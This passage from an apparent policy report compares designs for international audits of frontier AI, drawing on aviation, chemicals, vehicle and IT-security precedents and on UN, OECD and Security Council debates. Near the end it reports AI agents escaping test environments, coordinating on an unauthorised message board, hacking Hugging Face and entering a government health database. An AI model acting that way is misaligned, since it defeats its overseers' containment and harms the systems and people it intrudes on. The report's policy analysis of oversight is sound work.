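ICAO's regional scores show how far law and practice can diverge. In 2024 the states of West and Central Africa averaged 83% on aviation law, above the world average, but 36% on resolving safety issues. A government could likewise copy another country's AI law within months and still have no staff who can test a frontier model.

Trager and colleagues would probably want the organisation to grade outcomes as well as laws, as the FATF does. ICAO has begun training its auditors to distinguish processes that a regulator uses from those that merely exist. For AI, auditors could ask how many undeclared training runs the regulator has found, or repeat a sample of its tests. Repeating the tests would be far more convincing, but it would require some of the access to models that certification is meant to make unnecessary, and I do not see how the design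 solves this problem.

Audits of regulators also go out of date. ICAO carried out 20 activities in 2025 and postponed seven. It recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. It has never audited six states, including Somalia and Yemen. Serkan Simitcioglu, who joined ICAO in 2026 as the deputy director responsible for monitoring, sees a clear need to explore time limits for old audit results, though ICAO has not decided on any. ICAO's latest audit questions came out at the end of 2024, but those on safety management took effect only in August 2026, and an AI regulator could lose its best testers to a developer in less time than that.

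### Whether the United States and China would take part

Large powers might accept international audits of their AI regulators, since ICAO has audited the aviation regulators of both the United States and China. But Trager and colleagues accept that the interests of large powers are closer in aviation than in AI, where some governments might use the audits to learn about their rivals' developers. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, much as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. They also count on states taking part because they want to sell to member countries.

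How much pressure such audits can put on a state depends on which state it is. The United States can bar a foreign airline because the airline usually needs the American market more than Americans need the airline. No G20 country was on the FATF's June list, although South Africa had left it only the previous October. The states that most need to be examined on AI are also the ones that make the AI products other countries want to buy.

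If an American developer earns 5% of its revenue in member states, a ban costs it that 5%, while the members lose all access to its models. The members will probably give in first. If they account for 40% of its revenue, the developer has a strong reason to ask its government to join. The design therefore needs several large markets at the start. The EU could be one. The president of its Commission signed the September call to explore an institution, but banning American models would be a much larger step.

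Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This supports the general approach, but it is weaker evidence for AI, because states may be more willing to attach penalties to agreements they already intend to keep.

Another problem is that a certificate covers a whole country. If the American regulator failed to control one careless developer, withdrawing the certificate would shut out every other American developer too. The organisation would hesitate to do that to its most important member. Something like the grey list would give it a step short of withdrawal, but a fault in a single model would still need a separate remedy.

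The proposal excludes AI that a state builds for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, on the grounds that arms control is slow and should not delay civilian rules. That reason is fair, but a government could use the exemption to keep its most capable model away from the regulator being audited.

### Whether an import ban would be legal

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require a member to treat similar products from all other members alike. A ban on AI from uncertified states would break this rule unless it fit one of the exceptions. Governments may restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. They may also act to protect their essential security interests.

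WTO judges decide whether a measure is "necessary" by considering how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on agreed international standards would probably pass this test, as long as it reduces the risks. They add that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all.

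The test of alternatives looks harder to pass than they suggest. If a developer in an uncertified state paid a respected foreign laboratory to audit its model, and the model did well, admitting it would protect the Kenyan hospitals about as well as banning it and would restrict trade less. Members could allow such individual exceptions, but then the developer would have less reason to press its government to join.

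Members would also have to be as strict with domestic developers as with foreign ones. In 2005 the WTO's appeals body accepted that American bans on online gambling were meant to protect public morals. It still ruled against the United States because the country had not shown that the bans applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A member that barred foreign AI while its own regulator ignored local developers could lose a case for the same reason.

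WTO panels have interpreted the security exception narrowly. In 2022 they rejected the American argument that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, but the appeals body had no one left to hear the case because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government can therefore lose a trade dispute and keep the measure in place. This makes an illegal ban easier to maintain, but it also leaves members with less protection if another state retaliates.

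International standards would strengthen the members' case, since the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on them. But under that agreement a body counts as international only if its membership is open to all WTO members. A small group could found the organisation, but it would have to let other WTO members join for its standards to qualify.

### Tracing AI through a supply chain

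Certifiers already trace some goods that look the same whether or not they are certified. Under the Forest Stewardship Council's system, a certified plank passes only between certified companies from the forest to the shop. Trager and colleagues note that people can mark digital files in comparable ways, but concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control frameworks will have to develop further.

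The import rule is very broad because it covers any AI involved in developing a product. Suppose a Canadian company writes the patient-ranking software with help from a coding model trained in an uncertified state. The finished program may be identical to one that a person wrote, so Kenyan customs officers might test it and find no sign of the model. They would have to rely on the company's records, and a dishonest company would leave the model out of them.

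A narrower ban would be easier to enforce. Members could bar the sale of access to uncertified frontier models, which come from a few known developers, and ignore products that such models only helped to make. Restricting chips would also be more practical. But the leading designers of AI chips are based in the United States, so if it stayed out, members would have far fewer chips to withhold.

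## States accepting each other's audits

In the most decentralised design, known as mutual recognition, national bodies audit models by a shared method, and other states accept the results without repeating the work. No international body examines the models. Kenya, for example, would receive the American audit of a model, whereas under jurisdictional certification it would learn only that the American regulator had passed an inspection.

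Before Kenya relies on that audit, it has to believe that the test method is sound and that the testers were careful and kept honest records. It also needs someone outside the American government to check the American authority, which may be tempted to go easy on an American company. Kenya needs a way to stop accepting the audits if that authority no longer does its job properly. The OECD has spent more than 40 years building a system like this for chemicals.

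### How the OECD does it for chemicals

Governments usually require toxicity tests before a company can sell a new pesticide. A company that sells in many countries could pay for the same tests several times. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, a test done properly in one country counts in all 38 member countries and in seven others, according to the OECD.

The duty to accept comes from the OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981). A Decision of the organisation's Council binds every member that does not abstain when the Council adopts it, while a Recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD sets three conditions for a study:

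1. The laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP).
2. A national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory.
3. The OECD has evaluated that monitoring programme, and the programme passed.

A test guideline sets out how to run one kind of test, for example how many rats to dose, with how much and for how long. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers how the laboratory is run, such as who is responsible for a study and how staff record and report the results. The system needs both, because a laboratory could follow the rat guideline exactly and still lose records.

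Members promised to accept data from each other's laboratories before they agreed to check those laboratories. The Government of Canada explains that members agreed only in 1989 to monitor laboratories through inspections and audits of individual studies, and limited the duty of acceptance to data from countries that had set up a monitoring authority.

To evaluate a national programme, three experts chosen by the OECD's Working Group on GLP visit the country and report back to the group. They assess how the authority supervises laboratories but do not redo the laboratories' experiments. Each programme gets a visit about every ten years, and the pandemic delayed all the visits planned for 2020 and 2021 until 2022 or later.

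States can also accept each other's audits only in part. Argentina's recognition covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), so other countries do not have to accept its tests of medicines. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists seven member countries without a successful evaluation: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg. They must accept other countries' data, but other countries do not have to accept theirs. A country whose programme failed a later evaluation would presumably be in the same position, so the system could suspend trust in a country without expelling it.

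Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. A newcomer starts as a "provisional adherent" and must accept data from the others, but they don't have to accept its data. While the newcomer builds a monitoring programme, the OECD invites it to attend working group meetings and training courses and to observe evaluations of other countries. If it passes its own evaluation, the Council can invite it to become a full adherent with the same rights and obligations as a member. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full adherents, but China has not.

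The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system obliges governments to accept each other's data but not each other's conclusions. One government can ban a pesticide and another can approve it after reading the same rat study. Governments also share their written reviews of pesticides. A full review takes about 1.95 person-years, and officials estimated that starting from another country's review saves 1.02 of them. A country that accepts foreign audits of AI models would likewise still need people who can interpret them.

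### Where the savings figure comes from

The OECD says that MAD saves about €309 million a year. The estimate dates from 2019, and the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows how the organisation calculated it. About two-thirds comes from pesticides:

- Companies bring 11 new pesticides to market each year and spend about €21.5 million on testing each one, or €236.5 million in total.
- They sell each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions, so 2.5 regions rely on tests done elsewhere.
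- Without common rules, each of those regions would reject an estimated 35% of the tests, and companies would have to repeat them.
- The saving is therefore €236.5 million × 2.5 × 35%, or about €207 million.

The same method gives €61 million for biocides and €45 million for new industrial chemicals. The OECD then adds some smaller items and subtracts €8.4 million in costs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that regions would reject 35% of the tests. At 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to €59 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative, because countries are unlikely to accept so much data from methods that differ from their own. That is plausible, but the percentage comes from surveys of the industries that benefit. The costs cover only the OECD's staff and the time and travel of national delegates, not what governments spend on inspecting laboratories. MAD probably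 saves a lot of money, but the €309 million figure is imprecise. The OECD also did not estimate how many bad studies the system catches.

For AI, the scarce resource would be skilled staff. The earlier example of 30 audits a year needed about 65 full-time auditors. If ten states each audited all 30 models, they would need about 650 in total. With mutual recognition, they could share about 65 auditors and add some staff to check each other's work.

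This comparison assumes that all ten states would otherwise do the audits, and Kenya almost certainly would not. Kenya would save little or nothing, but it would get information it has no other way to obtain.

The chemical system also works because governments require the tests. Companies want mutual acceptance because they would otherwise pay for the same tests twice. Where a government lets a developer sell a model without an audit, the developer has no duplicate costs to avoid and little reason to lobby for mutual acceptance. If more states made testing mandatory, as the September call asked, developers would probably want mutual acceptance much more.

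### Vehicles and IT security

Under a 1958 UN agreement, states recognise each other's approvals of vehicles and parts. If one country's authority approves a type of headlamp under a UN regulation, other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval. This goes further than the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, under which countries accept each other's test data but not each other's approvals.

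The latest addition covers fully autonomous driving systems. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for them, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told the parties that it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Even if the regulation is adopted, it will not bind states that object, and those that agree can still delay applying it.

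An AI agreement could copy this procedure. States would not have to ratify every new test method, and each could opt out of any it distrusted. A state might accept foreign tests of hacking ability, for example, but not foreign tests of safety in its own languages. But seven months from vote to adoption is still slow compared with how often developers release models. The driving rules also came a decade after early predictions of widespread driverless cars, so regulators had more time than they expected, which AI regulators may not have.

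The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the forum established a separate global technical regulation on automated driving at the same meetings. Such regulations align technical rules without obliging countries to accept foreign approvals. The United States might prefer the same arrangement for AI, but it would give Kenya a good test method without any right to other countries' results.

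Recognition can also shrink, as it did under the Common Criteria, a shared set of rules for evaluating the security of IT products. The rules define seven levels of assurance, each requiring a deeper look into a product's design. Under an arrangement from 2000, members recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. Since September 2014, a new arrangement has generally limited recognition to certificates up to level 2 and those based on a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that members develop together for one type of product, such as encrypted drives. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a notice from Germany's IT security agency, BSI, gives the terms.

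Deeper evaluations rely more on the evaluator's judgement, which probably explains why states became less willing to accept them from abroad. For the same reason, states may end up recognising only the least important results of each other's AI audits. Standard question-and-answer tests would be the easiest to recognise, but the tests that matter most for safety often involve experts spending weeks trying to get dangerous behaviour out of a model.

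### The network of national AI institutes

The closest thing to a recognition system for AI audits is a network of government institutes. It grew out of a statement at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), where leaders of ten countries and the EU said they would promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods, but did not promise to accept each other's results.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The testing plan is the closest to mutual recognition. Members "may" run joint tests and share results from domestic evaluations,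 "as appropriate", so each can decide which results to withhold. They have since run joint tests, and the first was mainly meant to compare methods.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits a narrower purpose. The founding statement was largely about understanding and reducing risks, while recent documents focus more on the science of measurement and on helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence.

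American officials want to use the international AI measurement network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The American institute also has instructions to help industry develop voluntary standards. A binding duty to accept foreign audits would be hard to reconcile with these goals, and Chinese membership would be harder still.

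According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should give estimates of uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests. But they had not settled what information evaluators should share or how flexible a common report template should be. A recognition system would need rules on both, because a state cannot rely on a foreign audit that leaves out the details it needs.

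In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first shared guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). The guide explains how independent evaluators can choose a test, run it and fix errors. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and deals mainly with tests of what a model can do. It does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of models acting as agents or of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful, or how to interpret results. The members plan to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

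### What the network would need

| Requirement | Chemicals under MAD | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to accept results | Binding Decision | None |
| Test method | Guidelines for specific tests | One guide to automated tests |
| Laboratory quality | GLP and national inspections | No common inspection system |
| Checks on national authorities | Visits by three experts | None |
| Way to suspend trust | Acceptance depends on a successful evaluation | None |

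Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Institutes already send staff to the same meetings, and three experts from other countries could watch an institute carry out an audit and read its records. But ten years between visits would be far too long for AI.

The test method is a harder problem. The guide says evaluators should grade answers in the same way but can vary the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. Suppose the American institute spends a month refining its prompts and a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, while the Kenyan institute has only a week and the same model completes 35. Both institutes could have followed the guide. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record each change, which would help to explain the gap, but a third country still would not know which result to trust. Fixing the prompts would make results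 easier to compare, but it would also make it easier to underestimate a model.

AI models also change more than chemicals do. A pesticide's active ingredient is the same substance across countries and over time, so an old study can remain useful for years. A recognised audit of an AI model would have to identify the model's exact version and settings, and expire when they change substantially.

Even with all this in place, the United States might not want the duty to accept audits to be mutual. It would probably want Kenya and France to accept American audits of American models, but it might be less willing to treat a French finding of a serious fault in one of those models as valid evidence. One-way recognition would be easier to negotiate, but the country where the developers are based would then supply nearly all the evidence about them.

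### What Kenya gets if it only accepts results

If the network adopted MAD's rules and the American institute passed its evaluation, the institute would test the model used in Kenyan hospitals, with its safeguards off. It would send its report to Kenya and the European Commission, which represents the EU in the network. Irish authorities could check that the data centres were running the audited version. Kenya would learn whether the model could help someone break into the hospitals' computers, and could then decide, for instance, not to connect the model to their patient records system.

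In the existing systems, it is normal for a country to accept results without producing any, as Luxembourg does for chemicals. Cyprus joined the Common Criteria arrangement in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, which recognises certificates but does not issue them (Common Criteria, *News and Events*). But both countries belong to the EU and can draw on its rules and on expertise in other member states. Kenya would rely much more on the country whose company it was trying to check.

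If Kenya only accepted other states' audits, it would also get no answer about the Swahili notes unless the American institute had tested for that. Under a system like MAD, Kenya could still ask the developer for extra tests or refuse the model, because it would have agreed to accept data and not a decision. Under a system like the 1958 vehicle agreement, Kenya would have to accept an American approval as final for every fault the regulation covered. Kenya should therefore be much more cautious about accepting approvals than data, at least while it has people who can read the data. Without such people, the difference would be mostly theoretical.

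Kenya could benefit more by seeking recognition for one kind of test. Argentina is recognised for only some products, and Kenya's institute could ask its peers to evaluate it only for tests in Swahili. It would need Swahili speakers, doctors and people who can design a fair test, but not a team that can attack a frontier model with its safeguards off. If it passed, American and European authorities would have to accept its data, and hospitals in Tanzania could also use the data. The developer would have one set of Swahili tests that every member state accepted.

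The network would first have to agree on how to test whole products as well as models. Singapore's institute has published advice on this, but the network's members have not yet agreed on a common method.

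## The UN, the OECD or a new organisation as host

All three designs need an organisation to run them. Inspectors need a legal right to enter a developer's offices, auditors of national regulators need agreed standards, and states that accept each other's audits need someone to arrange the checks. Politicians usually suggest the UN or the OECD. But "the UN" could mean four different hosts, and the choice among them affects what an auditor could do at least as much as the choice between the UN and the OECD.

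### Four kinds of UN host

The easiest way to create a UN body is through a General Assembly resolution. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. Most questions need a simple majority, and important ones need two-thirds. But the Assembly's resolutions bind only the UN itself, on matters such as its budget, and governments can treat them as advice. The new body could publish test methods and audit any models that states or developers submitted, but it could not require them to submit any.

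In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. That vote was enough to start a panel that reads published research, but it would not have given inspectors access to an American developer's offices.

Member states pay for such bodies mainly through the UN's regular budget. The United States owes the largest share of that budget, 22%, so it would pay the most for an international auditor that its government opposes.

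A specialised agency, such as the aviation body ICAO, has its own treaty, members and budget, and a cooperation agreement with the UN. Its technical rules can carry more weight than a General Assembly resolution. ICAO's governing council adopts a safety standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object within a set period. A state that does not follow the standard must tell ICAO how its own practice differs. An AI agency with this power could update its tests without states having to ratify each change, as is the case with the UN's vehicle regulations.

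Parliaments would still have to ratify the founding treaty. ICAO's took from December 1944 to April 1947 to enter into force, even though governments all wanted much the same thing in aviation.

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a founding treaty but is not a UN specialised agency. It reports to the General Assembly and can refer violations directly to the Security Council. Its inspectors get their rights from separate agreements with individual states, so members can accept very different amounts of inspection. An AI body built this way could let the United States and China join on easier terms than Kenya. That may be the only way to persuade those two countries to join, but other members would have good reason to resent it.

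Treaty drafters can also make such a body very hard to start. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 30 years later some still have not. Its monitoring stations already operate because the signatories fund them through a preparatory commission, but nobody can demand the on-site inspections the treaty provides for. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China could end up in the same position.

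Only the Security Council can bind every state. A binding decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In 1991 the Council ordered Iraq to admit weapons inspectors, but Iraq had just lost a war. A closer precedent is resolution 1540 of 2004, in which the Council required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and set up a committee to which states report.

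In theory, the Security Council could likewise order every state to regulate its frontier developers and report on its progress. But the 2004 resolution targeted terrorists, whom none of the five permanent members wanted to protect, while an AI resolution would mostly affect companies in two of those five countries.

### How the OECD could host it

The OECD's 38 members include the United States, Japan and much of Europe, but not China, India or Kenya. Its Council can adopt binding Decisions, such as the one behind its chemical testing system, and Recommendations, which carry only political weight. The OECD's 2019 principles for trustworthy AI are a Recommendation.

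The OECD Council acts by consensus, which can seem to give each of its 38 members a veto. If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, all 38 would agree about 14% of the time, compared with 60% for a group of ten. Real governments bargain and influence each other, so these figures only illustrate how quickly unanimity gets harder as a group grows.

An OECD member can abstain from a Decision instead of blocking it, and the Decision then binds the other members. The OECD Council created the International Energy Agency (IEA) this way in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo and about nine months after the conference that started the talks. The IEA was set up as an autonomous agency inside the OECD, with weighted voting. Finland, France and Greece abstained, and France joined in 1992. An AI audit agency could follow the same path if the United States abstained. But the IEA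 included the largest oil consumer from the start, while an AI agency without the United States would lack the largest AI developer.

The OECD can also run programmes in which non-members have an equal say. Its Global Forum on tax transparency has more than 170 members, including China and Kenya. Reviewers from other members examine each country's laws and how well its tax authority exchanges information in practice. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' measures against money laundering, also has its secretariat at the OECD but makes its own decisions. So Kenya would not have to join the OECD to get a vote in an audit programme based there.

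The tax work also shows that an OECD agreement can lose a country's support after an election. The United States backed a global minimum tax on large companies in 2021. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States because Congress had never enacted it. An AI agreement that relied on an American president's signature, without legislation from Congress, would have the same weakness.

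OECD members pay dues that depend mostly on the size of their economies, and participants can fund particular programmes. The OECD employs many economists, lawyers and policy analysts, but like the UN, it would have to hire people who can test a frontier model, or borrow them from national institutes.

### A new organisation outside both

A group of states could also create a new organisation by treaty. The founders could choose their voting rule, admit only states they trust with sensitive results, and pay testers more than the UN's common salary system allows. Higher pay would be especially useful for recruitment because AI developers pay so well. But the founders would have to arrange things that the UN and the OECD already have, such as legal immunity for staff, secure buildings and a way to settle disputes. Countries outside the group would also have little reason to trust its findings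 about their companies.

The table compares the hosts. The starting times are rough estimates from the precedents above and assume that the necessary states agree.

| | General Assembly body | Specialised agency | IAEA-type body | Security Council | OECD programme | New club |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Recommends | Treaty; standards with opt-outs | Treaty plus agreements with each state | Binds all states | Decisions bind members that do not abstain | Treaty binds its parties |
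| Members | 193 | States that ratify | States that ratify | 15 decide for 193 | 38, plus non-members that join | Founders and states they admit |
| Decision rule | Majority or two-thirds | Often two-thirds of a council | Board vote | Nine votes and no veto | Consensus, with abstentions | Founders choose |
| Funding | UN budget, donations | Members' dues | Members' dues | UN budget or special fund | Dues, participants' payments | Members' dues |
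| Technical staff | Mostly outside experts | Own staff on UN pay | Own inspectors on UN pay | Inspectors hired for one case | Analysts, with testers on loan | Own testers and pay scale |
| Time to start | About a year | Two years or more | One to four years | Weeks | One to two years | One to two years |
| Legitimacy | Broad | Broad if most states join | Broad, but unequal duties cause resentment | Legally strong, but five states can exempt themselves | Strong among rich countries | Weak outside the club |

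No host does well on every criterion. The Security Council could act fastest and with the most force, but its voting rule makes that very unlikely for AI. The General Assembly could start a body over American objections, but the auditors would depend on American goodwill to do their work. An OECD programme is a compromise, with binding rules for some states and a way for others to take part.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

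The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can audit AI models. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The members have no right to see developers' records or test unreleased models.

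The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, eleven months after the Assembly created it. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report presented evidence of human rights violations and growing harm to women and children, and pointed to an urgent need for guardrails.

A later brief from the panel came closer to what an auditor would examine. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief was useful, but it came after the event, whereas an audit would ideally have found weaknesses in the test environments before the agents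 did.

The Dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and other groups to talk. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its first session, in Geneva in July, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. At the session, António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network to build countries' capacity and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these would audit frontier models, though the fund and the network could help countries train people to understand audits.

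States could give both bodies stronger mandates, but perhaps not soon. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that the only scheduled review of them is in 2027 or 2028. The one-year deadline in Guterres's Bridgetown request for a framework falls in November 2027. Any government can propose a new resolution without waiting for the review, but Oweke said that convincing the United States to give the UN more than a convening role would be "an extremely uphill task".

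### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD has gone further than the UN in getting information from developers. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks known as the Hiroshima Process. Its 11 actions include testing models before release, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for developers to report how they apply the code.

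An organisation that chooses to take part fills in a seven-part questionnaire. It covers how the organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how its work serves wider human interests. The OECD publishes the answers online.

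The first 20 or so reports came out in 2025. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, as well as some small firms and a private school. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part. Because participation is voluntary, the reports provide little information about the developers with the most to hide.

The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. If a developer writes that outside experts test its models before release, the OECD does not ask to see a contract, a test result or the model itself. The framework therefore collects first-party statements, which makes it much closer to a company's unaudited annual report than to an audit.

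It could still be a good starting point for an audit. Every developer gets the same questions, so an auditor could take an answer such as "we test every major update for hacking ability", pull the records for five updates and check whether the tests took place. The Kenyan hospitals' regulator could also ask the supplier for its report before signing a contract, but the developer is not required to have written one.

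The OECD also tracks incidents through its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects cases from news media around the world. According to the OECD, the UN panel's preliminary report drew on the monitor and other OECD resources. The two organisations already divide some of the work in this way, with the OECD supplying data and the UN's experts assessing it for a larger group of countries. But a monitor based on news reports will miss incidents that developers keep quiet, which an audit body would need to find.

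### Should the UN leave technical rules alone?

A United Nations University paper argues that the UN should build norms for AI and leave technical regulation to others. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, such as that nobody should use AI to develop biological weapons. A technical rule might set how many experts should try to get a model to help develop such weapons, how long they should try, and what result counts as a failure.

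This division makes sense because norms last and benefit from the backing of 193 states, whereas a test method needs specialists, may go out of date within months, and gets worse if diplomats trade parts of it for concessions elsewhere. In a related view, Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that states should govern AI nationally wherever they can, and that the UN should focus on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

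However, UN agencies already write very technical rules. ICAO sets standards for aircraft and airports, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and sets telecoms standards. The ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has argued that standards can turn broad promises on AI safety into practical requirements. The ITU has some access to expertise through its commission on AI, whose founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. But companies that help to write standards for themselves may make them easy to meet.

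A norm is also hard to enforce if nobody has defined how to measure compliance. Suppose all UN members agree that no model should help an amateur make a pathogen. An American institute tests a model with biologists for six weeks and passes it. A developer elsewhere passes its own model after a short automated quiz. Both can say they respect the norm. If the UN stays out of the technical work, the countries where developers are based will decide what counts as compliance. Countries without developers, such as Kenya, will have a vote only on the norm itself, which matters less than how compliance is measured.

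The argument against hosting the audit system at the UN applies more strongly to the General Assembly and the central secretariat than to the UN system as a whole. An Assembly committee should not choose the prompts for a hacking test, but a specialised agency with its own engineers might do so reasonably well. A good compromise would be for the UN to decide what models must not do and for a technical body to decide how to test for it.

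### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026, two days after national leaders published their call for control of frontier models, the Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

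Three company heads and one scientist briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what they proposed:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common standards for testing the risks of misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents.
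- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new threats.
- Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
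- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their AI agents do, and warned against letting fear drive decisions.

Amodei's verification system comes closest to an international audit, since states can hardly verify a promise about a model without examining the model or relying on someone who has. Bengio's licensing would attach consequences to an audit, because a regulator could refuse a licence after a bad result. Altman's standards would help auditors but would not create an auditing body. However, Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

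These requests have limited significance. The speakers asked for outcomes without specifying which institution should deliver them, and a developer loses little by endorsing international rules that its own government is certain to block. Still, their requests were more specific than those of many governments, and they make it harder for other states to dismiss common tests as hostile to the industry.

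Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the official text of the speech, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

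This is a settled position. Kratsios told the Council a year earlier that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an American official offered "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market economies, as the alternative. These statements rule out American support for a UN inspectorate under the current administration. They leave more room for the United States to agree on test methods with allies, and it already helps to write such methods in the network of national AI institutes.

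France, which chaired the meeting, wanted the opposite. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and to strengthen safeguards and oversight. Russia said each state should decide on its own controls and any dialogue should rest on consensus between governments, as 谭 reported for Xinhua. Three permanent members therefore disagreed openly about who should oversee AI, with the United States and Russia against international control and France for it.

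### China's position and its own organisation

China supports the UN, but within limits. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models and said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He also warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique", and China would probably describe an audit body made up of American allies in the same way.

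China risks little by backing oversight in principle while the United States is sure to refuse it. Willingness to let foreign auditors examine an unreleased Chinese model would be a better test of its support, and China has not publicly offered that.

Another possible host is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai. The stated aims were to cooperate on innovation, help developing countries get more from AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards. The proposal did not include inspections. Kenya might find the organisation attractive for the same reasons it would value help from the UN, but inspectors from Shanghai would find it as hard to get into American developers' offices as inspectors from Paris would find it to get into offices in Beijing.

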